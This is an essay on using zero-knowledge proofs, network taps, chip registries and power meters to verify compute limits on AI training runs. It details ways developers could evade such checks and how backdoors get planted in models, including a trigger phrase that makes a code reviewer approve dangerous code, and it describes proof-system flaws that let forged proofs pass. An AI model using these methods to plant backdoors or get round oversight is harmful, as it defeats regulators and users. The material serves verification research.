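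The auditor could cover more steps by taking only a few samples from each table. Those samples would be enough to catch a swap of all the weights, which would leave a large share of some table wrong at that step. But the developer keeps only hashes of most intermediate values and would have to rerun every challenged step to recover them, so challenging every step could come close to repeating the whole training run.

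### A running limit on compute

A step proof can also carry a counter of the operations used so far. If a step uses F_step operations according to the specification, the circuit enforces

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step and F(t) ≤ F_max

The developer commits to a compute limit, F_max, before the run. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and each step takes 10²⁰, the operation counter reaches the limit after 100,000 steps, and no valid proof can exist for the next step. Enforcing the limit requires only one extra addition and one comparison in each step's proof. The same method can limit the number of steps or show that the run contained no reinforcement learning. A related method can bound the share of the training data that a public classifier flags as dangerous.

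The counter adds up only the work that the specification declares, so the auditor also has to look for undeclared work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a developer who trains a larger model than declared, uses more data or runs more steps. One or two challenges would expose a larger model, because it would have weight tables of the wrong shape or too many layers. Extra steps produce extra network traffic.

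If a developer trains on extra data, some batches will contain examples that aren't in the committed dataset. If the developer uses α times the declared data, Q random checks of the inputs will detect this with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99% chance of detection takes two checks if the developer used ten times the declared data, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

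These numbers are encouraging for a regulator mainly concerned with a compute threshold. But the list leaves out the case where a developer substitutes weights trained elsewhere. The substituted model could have the declared shape, every batch would contain the declared data, and the number of steps would be right, but the counter would miss most of the computation used to produce the final model.

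### A few per cent, or 500,000 times?

Experts have generally called proofs of frontier training impractical. Yonadav Shavit judged in 2023 that the available techniques couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 5 × 10⁵ in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre's group put the overhead of its own design at 2–10%.

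The 5 × 10⁵ overhead is for proving the entire training computation, which would cost $50 trillion for a $100 million run. The 2–10% is how much the design slows down or adds to the training itself, mainly by making the GPUs deterministic and hashing their results. It doesn't include the proofs, but the design needs so few that they would cost only about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

Proving a training step takes roughly two million times as much GPU time as running it, even with sampling inside the step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints per step, which would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours (26,000 seconds) to prove at a combined 10⁹ constraints per second. Their estimate assumes a batch of just 2,048 tokens, which a single H100 could process in about 12 seconds at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The design is practical because it leaves nearly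 all steps unproved.

The small batch also makes the seven-hour estimate look optimistic, since real batches at this scale contain millions of tokens. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so with a million tokens the same arithmetic gives about four days per step, unless the auditor also samples within each sum. The estimate also assumes a proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic.

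The evidence for the 2–10% figure is better, though it comes from a much smaller model. To reproduce a challenged step exactly, the developer has to make its GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s. It was 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the backward pass of the attention mechanism, and it could well keep growing with longer sequences. They estimate that hashing about 35 GB of values per step would add another 0.5–1.5%.

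Those tests didn't include tensor parallelism, which frontier training usually uses to split each matrix product across several GPUs. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results at every layer, and the standard software doesn't add large tables in a fixed order. The deterministic settings reduce bandwidth by 64–89%, and the better of them could add another 6–10% to the time per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing custom software to avoid this.

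### An unbuilt design

Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems, any of which could delay it. They compare that timeline with six to ten years for chips designed for verification.

They consider proving the backward pass the riskiest of these problems and write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a million or more parameters. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kaizen and zkDL both did it for about 10 million using fixed-point arithmetic. Their narrower claim, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, is easier to defend. They aim to prove backpropagation for a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, with at least a million parameters and gradients that match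 the GPU's to the last bit. They admit that a fundamental obstacle to this would force them to redesign the protocol.

The design also omits mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. The model computes this routing as it runs, so the specification can't fix it in advance. The developer would have to commit to the routing at every step and prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores, using a set rule to break ties.

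Reinforcement learning is missing too, although developers increasingly rely on it to improve a model's reasoning after pre-training. The model learns from answers it writes during training, so the developer can't commit to a dataset of them beforehand. A proof would have to show that the answers came from the current weights and a committed seed, and that the declared rule scored them. If another model scored them, its training would need a proof as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

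Hardware faults could cause false rejects. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of roughly one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. When the developer reruns an affected step, the fault won't recur, so the new values won't match the published hashes. If the auditor spreads about 10,000 challenges over 100,000 steps, some 10 to 100 would fall on affected steps, and an honest developer could fail some of them. The auditor can't automatically excuse these failures, because a dishonest developer would also blame the hardware.

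Storage space restricts when the auditor can request values from the training run. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB, and the cost estimate assumes that the developer keeps the last 100 copies, or 81 TB. Keeping all 100,000 copies would take 81 PB. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and replay the run from them, or the auditor could freeze and check each stretch of the run before the developer deletes its data. Under the proposed rules, a developer who can't produce a requested value fails the check, and the auditor doesn't request a different value instead.

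### Proving only the outcome

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT leaves the training steps out of the proof. The auditor chooses a performance measure and an acceptable range of scores. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks the test text, then proves the model's score on that text.

The default measure is the loss on the next token. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two tokens that actually come next, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08. A lower loss means better predictions. The auditor could also compare the losses on text about two groups of people, or score the model on requests it should refuse.

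A proof of this kind takes the same time whether the training run had a thousand steps or a million. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated proving time is 41–59 seconds for 512 tokens of text, not counting the 138–206 seconds it takes to commit to the weights once. For 13 billion parameters, the estimate is 131 seconds. Verification takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17–20 MiB.

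As Liang and colleagues point out, their system, zkLLMPoT, certifies a much larger model in less time than earlier systems spend on one training step. However, it proves only what the finished weights do, whereas Kaizen proves how the weights changed. zkLLMPoT is technically an inference proof on text that the auditor chose late in the process, so a developer who stole the weights could pass as easily as the one who trained them. The score also can't show how much computation the training took.

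The score can still be useful evidence for a narrower claim, such as a company's statement that it has adapted a model to medicine. In earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite, such training lowered the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a drop easily large enough for an auditor to notice. An auditor who suspects that a developer trained on a particular document could test the model's loss on it, since models tend to predict memorised text unusually well. A low loss would strengthen the suspicion without proving it, because the model might have learned from a similar document, and a high loss wouldn't rule it out.

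*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving the whole training process, but keeps a link to the data by proving that the model is close to an optimum. Suppose the loss has a single lowest point, as ½(w − 3)² does. The gradient at w is w − 3, so a gradient of 0.01 shows that w is within 0.01 of the best value, however the developer found it. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have a single lowest point, and many different sets of weights can have a small gradient, so the same test would reveal much less about a language model.

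## Tying the proof to the chips that did the work

A developer can prove every step of a training run and still break the rules, because the proof covers only the run the developer declared. Suppose a rule forbids training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations without permission. A company commits to a model with 100 billion parameters and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The company trains on 5,000 chips and lets the regulator attach instruments to them. It proves every step rather than a sample, and all the proofs pass.

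The finished weights take up 200 GB, which fits on a portable drive. The company copies them to 2,000 chips that a subsidiary rents in another country and continues training there. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so this adds 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about 87 days. The resulting model has been trained with a total of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 50% more than the rule allows.

The regulator has a valid proof that certain weights came from a certain procedure, but wanted to know whether the company had trained *any* model beyond the limit. The proof can't show this because the witness contains only the computation that the prover puts in it. Shavit (2023) makes the same point in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, noting that a company's published, verifiable records of its training runs wouldn't show that it had no other models.

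*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. The search must account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A zero-knowledge proof helps check declared work, but the search needs physical evidence.

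### Weights from before and after the run

The company could also do the extra training before the declared run and commit to the resulting weights as the run's "initial weights". Every later step would then follow from them correctly. The genesis proof doesn't prevent this, because it shows that the company holds the initial weights but not that they are untrained.

Shavit proposes that developers generate the initial weights from a short random seed with a known generator. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different sets of weights, a tiny share of all possible 200 GB files, so nobody could find a seed that produces a trained model. With a suitable generator, an auditor could check a random selection of the weights instead of all 100 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not cover where the initial weights come from in their security proof. They note that checking this would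 require exact public rules for turning the seed into weights, including how to round.

After the run, the developer can serve a different model from the one it proved. The training proof ends with a commitment to the final weights, and an inference proof starts from a commitment, so customers need to know that both commitments are to the same model. They may not match even when the developer is honest. Peigné-Lefebvre's design commits to floating-point weights, while Solberg's inference system uses a whole-number copy. The developer would have to prove that the whole-number weights are a rounded version of the floating-point ones, which takes far less work than proving the training. If it fine-tunes the model between the two proofs, it has to prove the fine-tuning steps too.

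None of this covers a model the company uses only internally, since no outsider receives an answer to check. Shavit adds that people can copy a model's weights and run them on consumer hardware without detection.

### A tap on the network

A large training run produces a lot of network traffic because the machines exchange activations and gradients at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor install a tap on the cables between the machines. The tap copies the traffic without altering it, then removes from the copy the counters and other fields that change with each transmission. It hashes the rest into a Merkle tree and records the root.

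Their example is a two-layer model split across two machines. Machine 1 computes the first layer and sends the result to machine 2. Suppose one activation is 0.75. The developer has committed to that number in its own hashes, and the same number must appear at a predictable position in the message the tap recorded. If the auditor challenges this activation, the guest program opens both hash trees and compares the values.

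The developer can then no longer invent a consistent set of numbers for a run that never happened, because the numbers must pass through the cables while the tap is recording. The recording can also reveal undeclared training without any cryptography. If the machines exchange gradients once per step and the developer declares 100,000 steps, a recording of 110,000 exchanges shows that the run included extra training.

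A tap shows what data crossed a cable, but not which chip computed it. A developer could compute the data elsewhere and replay it through the tapped machines. This would leave the tapped chips free for other work, but they couldn't cooperate on a second large run without sending more traffic past the tap.

Nobody has yet built a suitable tap, which would have to hash at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second and use an open design that both sides can inspect. The scheme from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also needs a rule for matching the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the proof, which is difficult because machines often send partial sums. If four machines hold gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and add them up in a ring, the cables carry 1, 3 and 6 before the total of 10. The developer may never have committed to the 3 or the 6. The layout of the bytes also depends on the settings of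 NVIDIA's communication software. One solution is to modify that software to use a fixed, documented layout, though someone would have to maintain the modified version.

The tap publishes only hashes of the traffic, because the traffic itself could reveal the model. The hashes also include a secret key that the auditor doesn't know, which serves the same purpose as the random string in a commitment. In one version of the design, the developer also has this key and could calculate valid hashes for traffic that never existed, so the auditor needs assurance that the hashes came from the tap. The security proof doesn't cover a compromised tap or one that colludes with the developer.

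### Why hardware trust returns

The proof's soundness doesn't depend on the prover's hardware, but using the tap means trusting hardware again. Cryptography can show that numbers are consistent with one another, but evidence of where and when a machine produced them can only come from a device that was there at the time.

The auditor has to trust the tap's manufacturer, the people who installed it and the seals that would reveal tampering. It also has to know that the developer hasn't laid another cable that bypasses the tap. The developer has to trust that the tap won't leak its secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore call for devices that both sides have vetted.

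Trusting a tap is still better than trusting the developer's GPUs. A tap does one simple job, and the auditor can choose its design and manufacturer. If the tap fails, a false computation still can't pass the mathematical check, but the auditor loses the evidence that links the computation to particular machines. The tap's main weakness is that it sits in a building the developer controls.

An attested network card could be available sooner. Many clusters already use network cards with their own processors, and signed software on the card could hash the traffic and sign the result. The auditor wouldn't need to install anything, but it would have to trust the vendor's keys and software on a card that the developer owns. Like attestation in general, such cards are therefore weak against someone with physical access. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend them for early adopters, but want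 every cluster to have auditor-owned taps in the long run because they consider the cards too weak against well-resourced adversaries.

Today's cards may also be too slow. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 can hash about 10 GB per second, a fifth of what a full 400-gigabit link carries. Its successor should reach about 40 GB per second.

Neither device can monitor traffic inside a machine, where the GPUs communicate over a separate connection called NVLink. This matters for proofs of the declared run, because developers often split each matrix product among the GPUs in one machine. It matters less for detecting hidden training, because a machine with eight GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about 99 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. But thousands of machines working separately could fine-tune small models or generate training data for a larger one without producing suspicious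 traffic between them.

To cover this gap, the GPUs themselves would have to hash the traffic and attest to the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find that NVIDIA's current confidential-computing features lack the interface and the speed to do this.

### Accounting for the other chips

The tap would not have caught the company in the opening example, because the 2,000 rented chips were somewhere else. A regulator has to know those chips exist before it can ask what they did.

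Shavit proposes an international directory that would follow each AI chip from the factory to its owner and through every resale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, which efficient AI training needs. The chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random times, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check the serial numbers, the saved hashes and any signs of tampering. The developer would have to explain each hash with a record of the training run it came from.

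The number of inspections depends on how much of the developer's stock the forbidden run uses. Suppose the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a developer with 100,000 chips performs twice that. At full speed, the half above the limit would occupy about 3,800 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, about 5% of those chips would have saved nothing during that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of containing evidence, and the chance of missing all the evidence with 63 inspections is

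(1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 10%

This comes to about 770 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 in 2021.

The estimate assumes that the directory is complete and that inspectors can spot tampering. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may not be able to find them all, and the company in the example needed only 2,000. Shavit also expected most hardware attacks to leave visible damage. That now looks optimistic for chips that rely on the server's main processor for attestation, because an owner could probably remove an interposer like those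 in the 2025 attacks before an inspection.

### Measuring power

At a known data centre, power meters can reveal work that the developer didn't declare. If the declared run accounts for the electricity use of 5,000 chips but the site draws enough for 10,000, the developer has to explain the difference. Baker and colleagues would combine such measurements with a check of the declared work, run on a small, physically secured cluster that both sides trust. The verified work should add up to the total estimated from the sensor readings. A zero-knowledge proof could replace part of that check.

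The developer could hide extra work by claiming that its declared run was inefficient. Suppose the 5,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but the developer claims 3 × 10¹⁴. The declared run takes 52 days, but the developer says it took 69. The extra 17 days are enough for another 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the chips draw power for all 69 days. The auditor therefore needs a good estimate of how fast the declared work should run and how much power it should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. The auditor also has to trust the sensors and make sure the site has no unmetered power supply.

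Meters can't detect a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Harack and colleagues say that satellite images and intelligence can show in broad terms how a state is investing in chips and electricity, but give little reliable detail about what the chips compute. They also assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train a large model across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

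The remaining evidence comes from people. An undeclared run needs engineers, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors will probably remain possible to evade until researchers solve many of the problems Baker and colleagues identify.

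### Faults that could hide a change

Even if an auditor accounts for every chip, a developer could disguise a deliberate change as a silent hardware error, known as silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of these errors in a run of 10⁷ GPU-hours. The auditor can't tell from a single flipped bit whether the change was deliberate.

Counting the errors wouldn't reveal a few deliberate ones. If an auditor expects 1,000 faults, chance will typically move the total by about 30 in either direction, and the estimated rate is uncertain by a factor of ten. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present this as an open problem and don't demonstrate an attack. But replacing the whole model would be hard to disguise. The auditor could look for the first operation whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. A fault would usually leave a few wrong values there, while replacing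 the model would leave billions.

The auditor needs to know what natural faults look like in order to recognise smaller deliberate changes. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that affected machines usually made few errors, but some values were wrong by large factors. The faults typically came from defects that appeared only under certain conditions or after long use. An auditor could therefore test the machine the developer blames, but a machine that passes might still be faulty.

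*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours to find more detailed patterns. It measured which bits tend to flip together and how errors cluster among calculations that the GPU runs as a group. An invented fault that doesn't fit these patterns would look suspicious, but a careful developer could copy the patterns.

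Having fewer faults to explain would also help. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a method that detects potentially harmful weight updates and repeats the latest step. The method reduced the damage in tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A developer that repeated a faulty step before publishing its hashes would fail fewer checks, and the auditor could then be stricter about the remaining errors. But the method isn't designed to catch every fault that resembles ordinary numerical noise.

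### Where the data came from

A commitment fixes the training data but does not establish where the data came from. A developer can commit to a collection of pirated books, describe it as licensed text and then prove that it trained on exactly that collection.

Signed provenance can help. A publisher signs the root of a Merkle tree that covers its documents, and the developer proves that every training example comes from a collection signed by an approved publisher. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer do this without revealing which documents it used. The proof also has to cover how the text was cleaned and tokenized, because otherwise the developer could start with a signed article and train on something else.

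The auditor must now trust the publishers and the security of their keys. A signature shows who released a file, but not whether its contents are true, legal or harmless. Most web pages are unsigned, so the organisation that collects them would have to sign the collection instead. The auditor would then have to trust that organisation's account of where the pages came from.

### Backdoors that survive a valid proof

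Training on data with a valid signature can still make a model misbehave. A backdoor makes a model act normally until it receives a particular trigger. For example, a developer might include 1,000 examples in which a code-reviewing model approves dangerous code whenever a certain phrase appears in a comment. If those examples are in the committed dataset, the proof of training passes, because the model was trained correctly on that dataset.

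Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a developer may not even need to alter the training data to plant a backdoor. They considered models whose training begins by drawing random features of the input. A dishonest developer followed the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but secretly chose the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could efficiently detect the backdoor, even with the complete model and its training data. The result covers learning with random features, which is not how language models are usually trained, but it shows why private randomness is dangerous. A proof of this training would pass if the random numbers were part of the witness and the statement didn't specify how the developer must draw them.

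A developer who picks the random seed could try a million seeds and commit to one that gives the initial weights a one-in-a-million property. Peigné-Lefebvre's design puts the training seed in the developer's private specification, so the hash fixes the seed without showing that the choice was fair. A better rule would have the developer commit to the data and procedure first, then take the seed from a public source that nobody can predict or control. The rule must also require a record of abandoned runs, or the developer could keep restarting until it gets a seed it likes.

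Public randomness blocks only some of the ways to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists the ways information about a trigger can reach a model.

| Route | What committed data and public randomness achieve | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on poisoned examples | They fix the examples | The model learns the backdoor and the proof passes |
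| Inputs specially optimised to plant the trigger | They fix the inputs | The developer can design the inputs before committing to them |
| Random numbers used in training | They prevent the developer from choosing the numbers | Repeated attempts, if the rules don't count restarts |
| Weights written directly into the model | They rule this out if the initial weights come from the seed and the developer proves every step | A change at a step that a sampled proof misses |
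| A secret supplied with the prompt, or an outside service that recognises the trigger | Nothing, because this happens after training | An inference proof has to cover the full prompt and any outside service |

Kaneko's main result concerns backdoors planted only through labels. Training a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples teaches it the rule behind the trigger. An investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule to similar accuracy. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

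Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the backdoor and the investigator's reconstruction became more accurate together. When Kaneko used a secret that is cryptographically hard to recover, both stayed at chance.

The investigator still needs access to the model's weights and labelled examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to find. A regulator who receives only a zero-knowledge proof has neither. The developer could run an agreed search for backdoors and prove the result without revealing the weights, but the proof would cover only the triggers that the search could find.

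## How false proofs have passed: statements, constraints and verifier code

A soundness error of 2^−127 applies to the protocol on paper, but the verifier runs software that implements it. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways to make such software accept false statements without breaking the cryptography, by using mistakes in the guest program, the circuit's constraints or the verifier's code.

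The best-documented cases come from cryptocurrency projects, which have relied on zero-knowledge proofs for about a decade and pay people to find flaws in them. The developers have patched the software in each case.

### A guest program that miscounted

In spring 2026, Google's Quantum AI group found a more efficient way for a quantum computer to perform a key step in breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Google explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that it wanted to warn people without giving attackers instructions. It therefore kept the quantum circuit (the list of operations the computer would perform) secret and published a zero-knowledge proof about it.

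The proof used SP1, a zkVM from Succinct Labs. The guest program read the secret circuit, simulated it on 9,024 random inputs and checked the answers. It also counted the operations, the qubits (the quantum computer's units of memory) and the Toffoli gates, an operation that is hard to build in quantum hardware. The public output was an upper limit on each count.

Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof with better results on every measure, and Google's original verifier accepted it (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026).

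| Proof | Operations | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest gates | 17,000,000 | 1,425 | 2,100,000 |
| Google, fewest qubits | 17,000,000 | 1,175 | 2,700,000 |
| Trail of Bits | 8,300,000 | 1,164 | 0 |

The firm's circuit contained nearly six million Toffoli gates, but the guest program didn't count them. The program never checked that the code identifying each operation was one of the 18 permitted values, and some invalid codes made the simulator perform a Toffoli gate without adding it to the total. Google's programmers had switched off some of the safety checks in the Rust programming language, presumably because each check adds steps that the zkVM has to prove.

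The program also failed to check that an operation's output was a different qubit from its inputs. This omission let the forged proof use a circuit that erased information, which made the computation much easier. Quantum operations have to be reversible, so it wasn't a valid quantum circuit.

SP1 correctly proved that Google's program had run and output those numbers. Google patched the program, and Trail of Bits notes that the flaws don't affect Google's scientific claims.

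A proof that a training run stayed below a compute limit would have a similar form. A guest program would read the developer's private records, add up the operations and publish an upper bound on the total. A dishonest developer could look for a record that the program accepts but doesn't count. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues puts the architecture in a private specification, so any program that reads it must work correctly even on specifications written to cause errors.

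Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator with good documentation. This is a strong argument for making guest programs public even when their inputs are secret, because an auditor who sees only a program's hash can tell which program ran but not whether it counts correctly.

### A missing constraint in a zkVM

Even if the guest program is correct, a flaw in the zkVM can let someone prove that the program did something it didn't. In June 2025, RISC Zero disclosed that its zkVM was missing a constraint. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), the flaw affected every instruction that reads two registers (small storage slots in a processor) and writes the result to a third. A malicious prover could make the simulated processor treat the first input as equal to the second.

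HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* gives the example of a program that divides 7 by 5 and reports the remainder, 2. The verifier would also have accepted a proof that the remainder was 0, which is what the processor gets if it reads 5 for both inputs.

The flaw could let a run that exceeded a compute limit pass verification. Suppose a guest program counts operations in units of 10^20, so that a limit of 10^25 is 100,000 units, and a run used 150,000. The program might reject the run if 100,000 is less than 150,000. With the flaw, a prover could make the program compare 150,000 with itself instead. Because 150,000 is not less than 150,000, the run would pass.

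Christoph Hochrainer reported the flaw through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems. RISC Zero rated it "Critical", but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-26449* (2025) gives it a severity of 2.7 out of 10, or "Low". A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on general-purpose severity scores to decide which flaws in a proof system are urgent. RISC Zero fixed the circuit, and the affected verifiers on blockchains stopped accepting proofs.

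### Four years of possible counterfeiting

The most serious case involves Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. Since outsiders can't see the amounts, they rely on zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that nobody is creating money. Zcash keeps its hidden coins in separate pools, and it introduced one called Orchard in May 2022.

To spend a hidden coin, the owner publishes a serial number called a nullifier, which depends on the coin and the owner's secret key. The network rejects any nullifier it has seen before, so nobody can spend the same coin twice. This works only if the circuit makes the owner use the right key. The circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve, called the base, by a number derived from the key, and checks that the result matches the coin's address.

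According to OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the circuit copied the base into many rows of a table. Its constraints forced all the rows to contain the same base, but did not force that base to be the coin's own.

An example with numbers modulo 97 shows why this matters. Suppose a coin has a base of 3 and an address of 12. The right key is 4, because 4 × 3 = 12. An attacker who uses the wrong key, 5, gets 15, and the check fails. But if the rows can hold any number in place of the base, the attacker can use 80. The rows still agree with each other, and 5 × 80 = 400, which is 12 modulo 97, so the check passes. The wrong key gives the coin a new nullifier, so the network treats it as unspent. The attacker can repeat this with other keys as often as they like.

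The same flaw allowed theft. Someone who knew the private details of another person's coin could have spent it without that person's spending key.

Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, discovered the flaw on 29 May 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) that Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, had hired him in April to look for such problems. He used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before, in a targeted review of the Orchard circuit. The model also helped him write a working exploit, which created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

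Zcash's developers disabled Orchard on 1 June and switched it back on about a day later with a corrected circuit, which added a constraint that the first row must equal the coin's real base. According to Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026), the fix was the second upgrade for security reasons since Zcash launched in 2016.

Ordinary testing could hardly have found the mistake, because honest software always fills in the right base, so every honest proof passes with or without the constraint. zkSecurity (2026), a firm that audited the corrected circuit the following week, describes this as a general problem with missing constraints of this kind. Testing random wrong values wouldn't have helped much either. In the example with numbers modulo 97, only one base out of 97 works with the wrong key, and in the far larger field that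 Orchard uses, a random guess would have almost no chance of finding it.

### What zero knowledge hid and what the turnstile limited

Nobody can tell from the proofs whether anyone exploited the flaw during those four years. A forged proof looks like an honest one, and the extra nullifiers look like those of honest payments. OSV notes that analysts can look for suspicious transaction patterns, but the results are inconclusive because honest users' behaviour varies so much.

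Wilcox and colleagues think exploitation is unlikely, because the flaw had escaped years of scrutiny by leading cryptographers and Hornby had unusually good tools. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on how skilled potential attackers were, which a proof system should make irrelevant. They also tell users not to rely on their assessment.

A much simpler rule, which Zcash calls the turnstile, limited the possible damage. Zcash records how many coins enter and leave each pool, and it rejects any withdrawal that would bring the total taken out above the total put in. These totals are public, so the rule doesn't depend on the Orchard circuit.

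Zooko Wilcox, Zcash's founder, put the legitimate amount in Orchard at 4.5 million coins, according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*. Suppose an attacker had forged another million. Holders would think they owned 5.5 million coins, but the turnstile would let only 4.5 million leave the pool. The total supply of Zcash would still be correct, and the loss would fall on whoever tried to withdraw last. The turnstile does not prevent theft, because stolen coins are genuine.

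Zcash then replaced Orchard with a new pool, Ironwood. The Merkle's *Zcash Proposes Ironwood, A New Shielded Pool to Restore Supply Verification* (2026) explains that the old pool no longer accepts deposits or internal payments, so its coins can only leave through the turnstile. Counterfeit coins therefore can't keep circulating among Orchard's users. Ironwood launched in July 2026, and by late November it held about 85% of all hidden coins, according to CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026).

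Wilcox distinguishes the claim that nobody ever made counterfeit coins from the claim that the current supply is sound. Ironwood guarantees the second, and the migration may provide some evidence about the first, since withdrawals that hit the limit would reveal counterfeits. If withdrawals never reach the limit, the question will stay open, because some honest owners may have lost their keys and an attacker could leave coins behind.

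A flaw in an AI proof system would leave a regulator with the same uncertainty about every proof made with the faulty version. But the regulator could order a developer to repeat its proofs with corrected software, whereas Zcash can't find its anonymous users and ask them to prove their old payments again. The developer could comply only if it had kept the weights, logs and other parts of the witness, so the rules should set a retention period. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget for keeping only the last 100 copies of the weights, which wouldn't be enough to repeat most of the proofs.

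Counting chips provides a rough counterpart to the turnstile. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic at its theoretical peak, so 5,000 of them can't reach 10^25 operations in less than about 23 days. A regulator who knows from inspections that a 20-day run used only those chips therefore knows that the run stayed below the limit, even if every proof was forged. The bound is loose because real training runs well below the theoretical peak.

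### Checks that verifiers left out

Even when the circuit is correct, the verifier code can omit a necessary check. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a missing comparison between two numbers in the verifier for Jolt, a zkVM from a16z crypto that relies heavily on sumcheck.

In the earlier sumcheck example, a dishonest prover supported a false total of 84 with a false polynomial. The verifier evaluated the polynomial at X = 4, got 64 and rejected the proof because the correct value was 4.

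In one optimised round, Jolt's verifier let the prover supply the polynomial's value and never checked it against the polynomial. In the example, the prover could have sent the same false polynomial and then claimed that its value at 4 was 4. Every later claim would have been true, so the verifier would have accepted the false total of 84.

The researcher demonstrated the flaw with a program that returns whatever number it receives. For the input 1,333,337, Jolt's verifier accepted a proof that the program had returned 1,333,338. The flaw affected the version of Jolt without zero knowledge. The fix compares the two numbers and rejects the proof if they differ.

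A related mistake appeared in stwo-cairo, the proof system of Starknet, a blockchain network that held about $400 million in user assets. Sun (2026), in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, explains that stwo-cairo checks lookups by adding fractions, as in the ReLU example. The proof includes a separate sum for each part of the circuit, and the verifier checks that these sums total zero.

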